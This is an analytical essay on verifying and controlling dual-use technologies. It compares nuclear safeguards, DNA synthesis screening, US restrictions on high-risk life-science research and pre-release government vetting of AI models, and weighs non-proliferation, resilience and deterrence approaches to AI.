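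*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Greater integration makes inspections riskier for the country that allows them. An inspector looking for banned armed drones in a drone factory could also learn about the weak points of other military drones and the design of commercial ones. By contrast, an inspector at a uranium plant would learn little about the country's tanks.

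Vaynman and Volpe tested these ideas on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Five changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Main obstacle | Examples | Cases with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Few | Long-range missiles since 1970 | 2 of 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Inspections reveal secrets, but are often unnecessary | Warships, aircraft, artillery | 16 of 16 |
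| Hard to tell apart | Low | Inspections are necessary, but tolerable | Nuclear and chemical technology | 3 of 6 |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Inspections are necessary, but reveal too much | Cyber weapons, recent drones, biotechnology | 1 of 5 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". The only agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking that members comply.

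The most persuasive cases are technologies that changed category. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were not, so the Americans stopped demanding inspections and the two sides agreed on limits. Space technology, however, became harder to distinguish from weapons. Early satellites had few uses and were easy to identify, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Those talks were stalling in 1979, when the two governments signed another missile treaty, so hostility between them can't fully explain the delay.

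The figures support distinguishability much better than integration. Governments reached agreements in all 18 cases where the uses were easy to tell apart, but in only four of the other 11, though victors imposed three of the 18 agreements on defeated countries. The evidence for integration depends heavily on the decision to put modern biotechnology in the dead zone and leave chemical technology out. Vaynman and Volpe give the two identical codes (hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones). If chemical technology were also in the dead zone, that group would have two agreements in six cases and the group above it two in five, which are similar rates. Chemical weapons inspectors do visit factories, so wide civilian use doesn't always rule out inspections.

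### Where nuclear technology, biology and AI belong

Vaynman and Volpe code nuclear technology as hard to distinguish but low in integration. They are coding the capacity to make bomb material, which is hard to distinguish because the same plant can produce fuel for a power station or the core of a weapon. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 called the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Klyman and Piliero see a clear line between civilian and military nuclear activities, but it is clear mainly to inspectors inside the plant. Vaynman and Volpe do not code warheads separately, but by their criteria a finished warhead would presumably belong with long-range missiles, because it is easy to recognise and has few uses.

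They also code biotechnology as being in the dead zone from 1953, when the revolution in molecular biology began. AI isn't among the 29 cases, and they place it in the dead zone only as a prediction in their conclusion. They expect military AI to look much like civilian AI unless inspectors can examine its inner workings. They also expect governments to refuse that access because so many other systems will depend on those workings.

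The computer chips behind AI have the same problem. In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe quickly code semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They left such technologies out of the main data because these are not themselves weapons or weapon platforms. Including them would also have made the theory look stronger than it is, since governments have had little reason to limit them by treaty anyway. Export controls on chips avoid part of this problem because a government can impose them without its rival's consent.

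In *Concluding Observations*, the final chapter of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' 2016 study, Harris reaches a similar ranking through different reasoning, with nuclear technology the easiest to govern, biology in between, and information technology the hardest.

| In 2016 | Nuclear | Biological | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Mainly enriched uranium and plutonium, both costly to make | More than 125 controlled pathogens and toxins, many cheap to grow | Nothing special |
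| Actors | Mostly governments; 15 countries could enrich uranium or reprocess fuel | Government, university and company laboratories in many countries | Anyone with a computer |
| Possible harm | Enormous loss of life and physical destruction | Enormous loss of life | Mostly economic |
| Treaty ban on weapons | Partial, since five states may keep theirs | Yes | No |
| International inspections | Yes | No | No |

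The main entries for nuclear weapons and biology still hold, but the United States has since tightened its own rules on biology considerably. The information column fits advanced AI less well, because training a leading model takes many advanced chips. Only a few companies can afford that many, and the United States restricts their export.

Harris also argues that governments gave up biological weapons, and most gave up nuclear ones, because millions of lives were at stake, whereas cyberattacks had caused financial losses but no deaths. Countries without the technology also wanted something in return, usually access to its peaceful uses. If AI models can help people make biological weapons, the stakes for AI are closer to those of biological weapons than to those of cyberattacks. However, political conditions may matter as much as the technology. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and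 colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb.

### Counting plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members without nuclear weapons to make enriched uranium and plutonium if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check that they use these materials peacefully. An American official explained in 1967 that satellites and spies could often find a nuclear plant, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

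Each country declares its material and facilities. Inspectors compare the records with the material itself by counting, weighing and taking samples, and leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits. For each plant they calculate:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and has 97 kg left, then 8 kg is missing. The IAEA treats that amount as roughly enough for one bomb. This method is less reliable at a large plant, where a 1 per cent measurement error on 8,000 kg a year could put the total off by 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore need the seals and cameras as well.

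Governments accepted this intrusion partly because it exposed little else. Vaynman and Volpe found that West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal nuclear industrial secrets, but mentioned no wider military danger. The officials also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb. But inspectors can only warn other governments. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

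This control applies to reactors, enrichment plants and other dual-use facilities, but not to the warheads of the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. It works because every nuclear bomb needs one of a few scarce materials. A biological equivalent would be harder to run because it would have to count organisms that reproduce.

### Screening DNA and reviewing experiments

Biology does have a partial bottleneck in DNA synthesis. A laboratory often orders a gene from a company, which builds the DNA from a sequence the customer sends. Before making it, the company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is.

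For years American companies screened orders for synthetic DNA voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes effect in stages and applies in full from October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Desktop machines that print DNA must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for federal funding for up to five years.

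The policy does not cover companies and individuals who use their own money. Suppliers that sell only to them have little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut those that do. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers called for a law covering everyone. Bills in both houses of Congress would partly achieve this. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers, which would spread the rules without a treaty.

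Screening catches dangerous orders, but the mousepox and bird flu experiments raised a different problem, because legitimate scientists did them openly. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), approved on 20 July, bars federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. These include helping it spread, resist vaccines or infect new species. Creating a mirror organism also counts. If an experiment only might have such a result, an independent panel must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists who unexpectedly get a dangerous result must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

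Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. A funding suspension under a May 2025 executive order remains in force until they do so and the review system exists.

Earlier American rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy considers what the research could lead to, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). Unlike the treaties' general purpose criterion, the policy does not treat a peaceful purpose as enough to make an experiment acceptable. The experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets would probably be ineligible for federal money today, although both teams wanted to prevent a pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that such broad definitions will hinder work on infectious disease and future outbreaks. Yet the policy also leaves a gap where AI has helped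 novices most, because it mostly exempts research done purely on computers, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

### Holding back AI models

An AI company can limit access to a model as long as the model runs on computers the company controls. It can vet customers, block some requests or withdraw the model. Once someone publishes the model's files, nobody can recall every copy.

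The US government began to use this form of control in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order described this as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and that they returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government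 had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The administration reportedly settled the details of its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing in early November. Unlike DNA suppliers, who can look up which orders they have to screen, AI companies can't look up which abilities would make the government block a model.

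### Bottlenecks or resilience?

Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, argue that non-proliferation is a brittle strategy for AI. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but it was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is so hard to do without. AI has no equivalent material, its basic techniques are widely known, and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, governments would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. They would face the same demands with each new digital technology.

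Kapoor and Narayanan favor investing in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They point to fuzzers, software that finds security flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Fuzzers have long been far better than people at finding these flaws, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them too, but fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The US government tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s but gave way, and encryption became the basis of secure online banking and shopping.

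An access control that fails completely once a capability leaks can still be worth having if it isn't the only defence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the control stops 95 per cent of attacks before a leak and none afterwards, while broader defences stop 70 per cent either way. Without a leak, 5 per cent of attacks succeed against the control alone, compared with 30 per cent against the broader defences alone. With a 50 per cent chance of a leak, the average for the control alone rises to 52.5 per cent. The broader defences do better once the chance of a leak exceeds about 26 per cent. If both are used and work independently, a 50 per cent chance of a leak means that about 16 per cent of attacks succeed on average.

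Resilience works least well against harms that spread faster than people can respond. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop, test and manufacture, and the deaths in the meantime are irreversible. Resilience also needs competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have invested too little in resilience, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the country's biosecurity system as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

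The two sides are closer on biology than you would expect from their labels. Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience measures include better DNA screening and tracking dangerous materials, both of which limit access at a physical bottleneck. They object mainly to making the AI model the bottleneck, because it can be copied for almost nothing. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines prevention with detection, tracing attacks to their source, response and recovery.

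Supporters of non-proliferation for AI usually treat chips as the bottleneck. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which participating countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict other countries' access to essential supplies. This follows the nuclear bargain quite closely, including the reward for joining. But smuggling and better algorithms make chips a much weaker bottleneck than fissile material, as Horowitz and Kahn argue.

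### Banning uses and buying time

Patel, who compares AI to industrialization, would ban specific destructive uses and leave the general technology alone. Similarly, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, governments agree on rules for how states behave instead of what they possess. Governments could check compliance by observing what a state does, without inspecting its computers.

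They also say the main drawback is that a government can respond only after the damage is done. This is tolerable for fraud and most cyberattacks, where victims can recover and the threat of punishment deters many offenders. It is a poor way to deal with an engineered pandemic, especially if the attacker expects to die. The record on cybercrime is also discouraging. Harris notes that 47 countries had agreed by 2016 to outlaw offences such as breaking into computers, yet governments and teenage hackers were still attacking computers every day.

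A more modest case for limiting access is that it gives defenders time. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use, and repairing them takes six months. If hospitals get the model three months before attackers get an equally good one, the period of danger falls from six months to three. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short delays can help in this way, and consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention.

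But the delay helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. If the hospitals' engineers can't get the model, or have no money for repairs, attackers will find the same flaws three months later. A ban on all foreign users also shuts out foreign defenders. These controls may also outlast their purpose. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing could protect established companies from new competitors, and a government that can withhold a model without publishing its reasons could use that power against a company it dislikes.

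### Deterring a rival's AI project

None of these measures would stop a powerful government determined to build superintelligence first. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed adapting nuclear deterrence to this problem under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Hatz explains it, rival powers could each attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, and this shared vulnerability could deter either from trying to dominate the other through superintelligence. The proposal is part of a wider strategy that also includes making the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

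In the earlier model of nuclear deterrence, the chance of retaliation has to exceed G/(G + C), where G is the possible gain and C the possible loss. A threat of sabotage would have to be much more certain than a nuclear threat, because sabotage does far less harm than the destruction of cities, and the gain from superintelligence could be enormous. If a government puts the gain from a lead in superintelligence at 990 and the loss from a wrecked data centre at 10, the threshold is 99 per cent. Deterrence would then fail unless the government was almost sure that its rival would notice the project and stop it in time.

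That confidence would be hard to create, because AI development is much harder to observe than a missile launch. The rivals would also need to know which step would trigger an attack, and AI may improve gradually without an obvious threshold. Repeated sabotage might still slow a project down even if it deterred nobody. But an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and a state could launch such an attack because it was mistaken about a rival's progress.

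Hatz also mentions a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that uses deterrence for nearly the opposite purpose. They suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. The two ideas would be hard to combine, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan depends on data centres remaining vulnerable, while Baum and colleagues want governments to be afraid to attack them.
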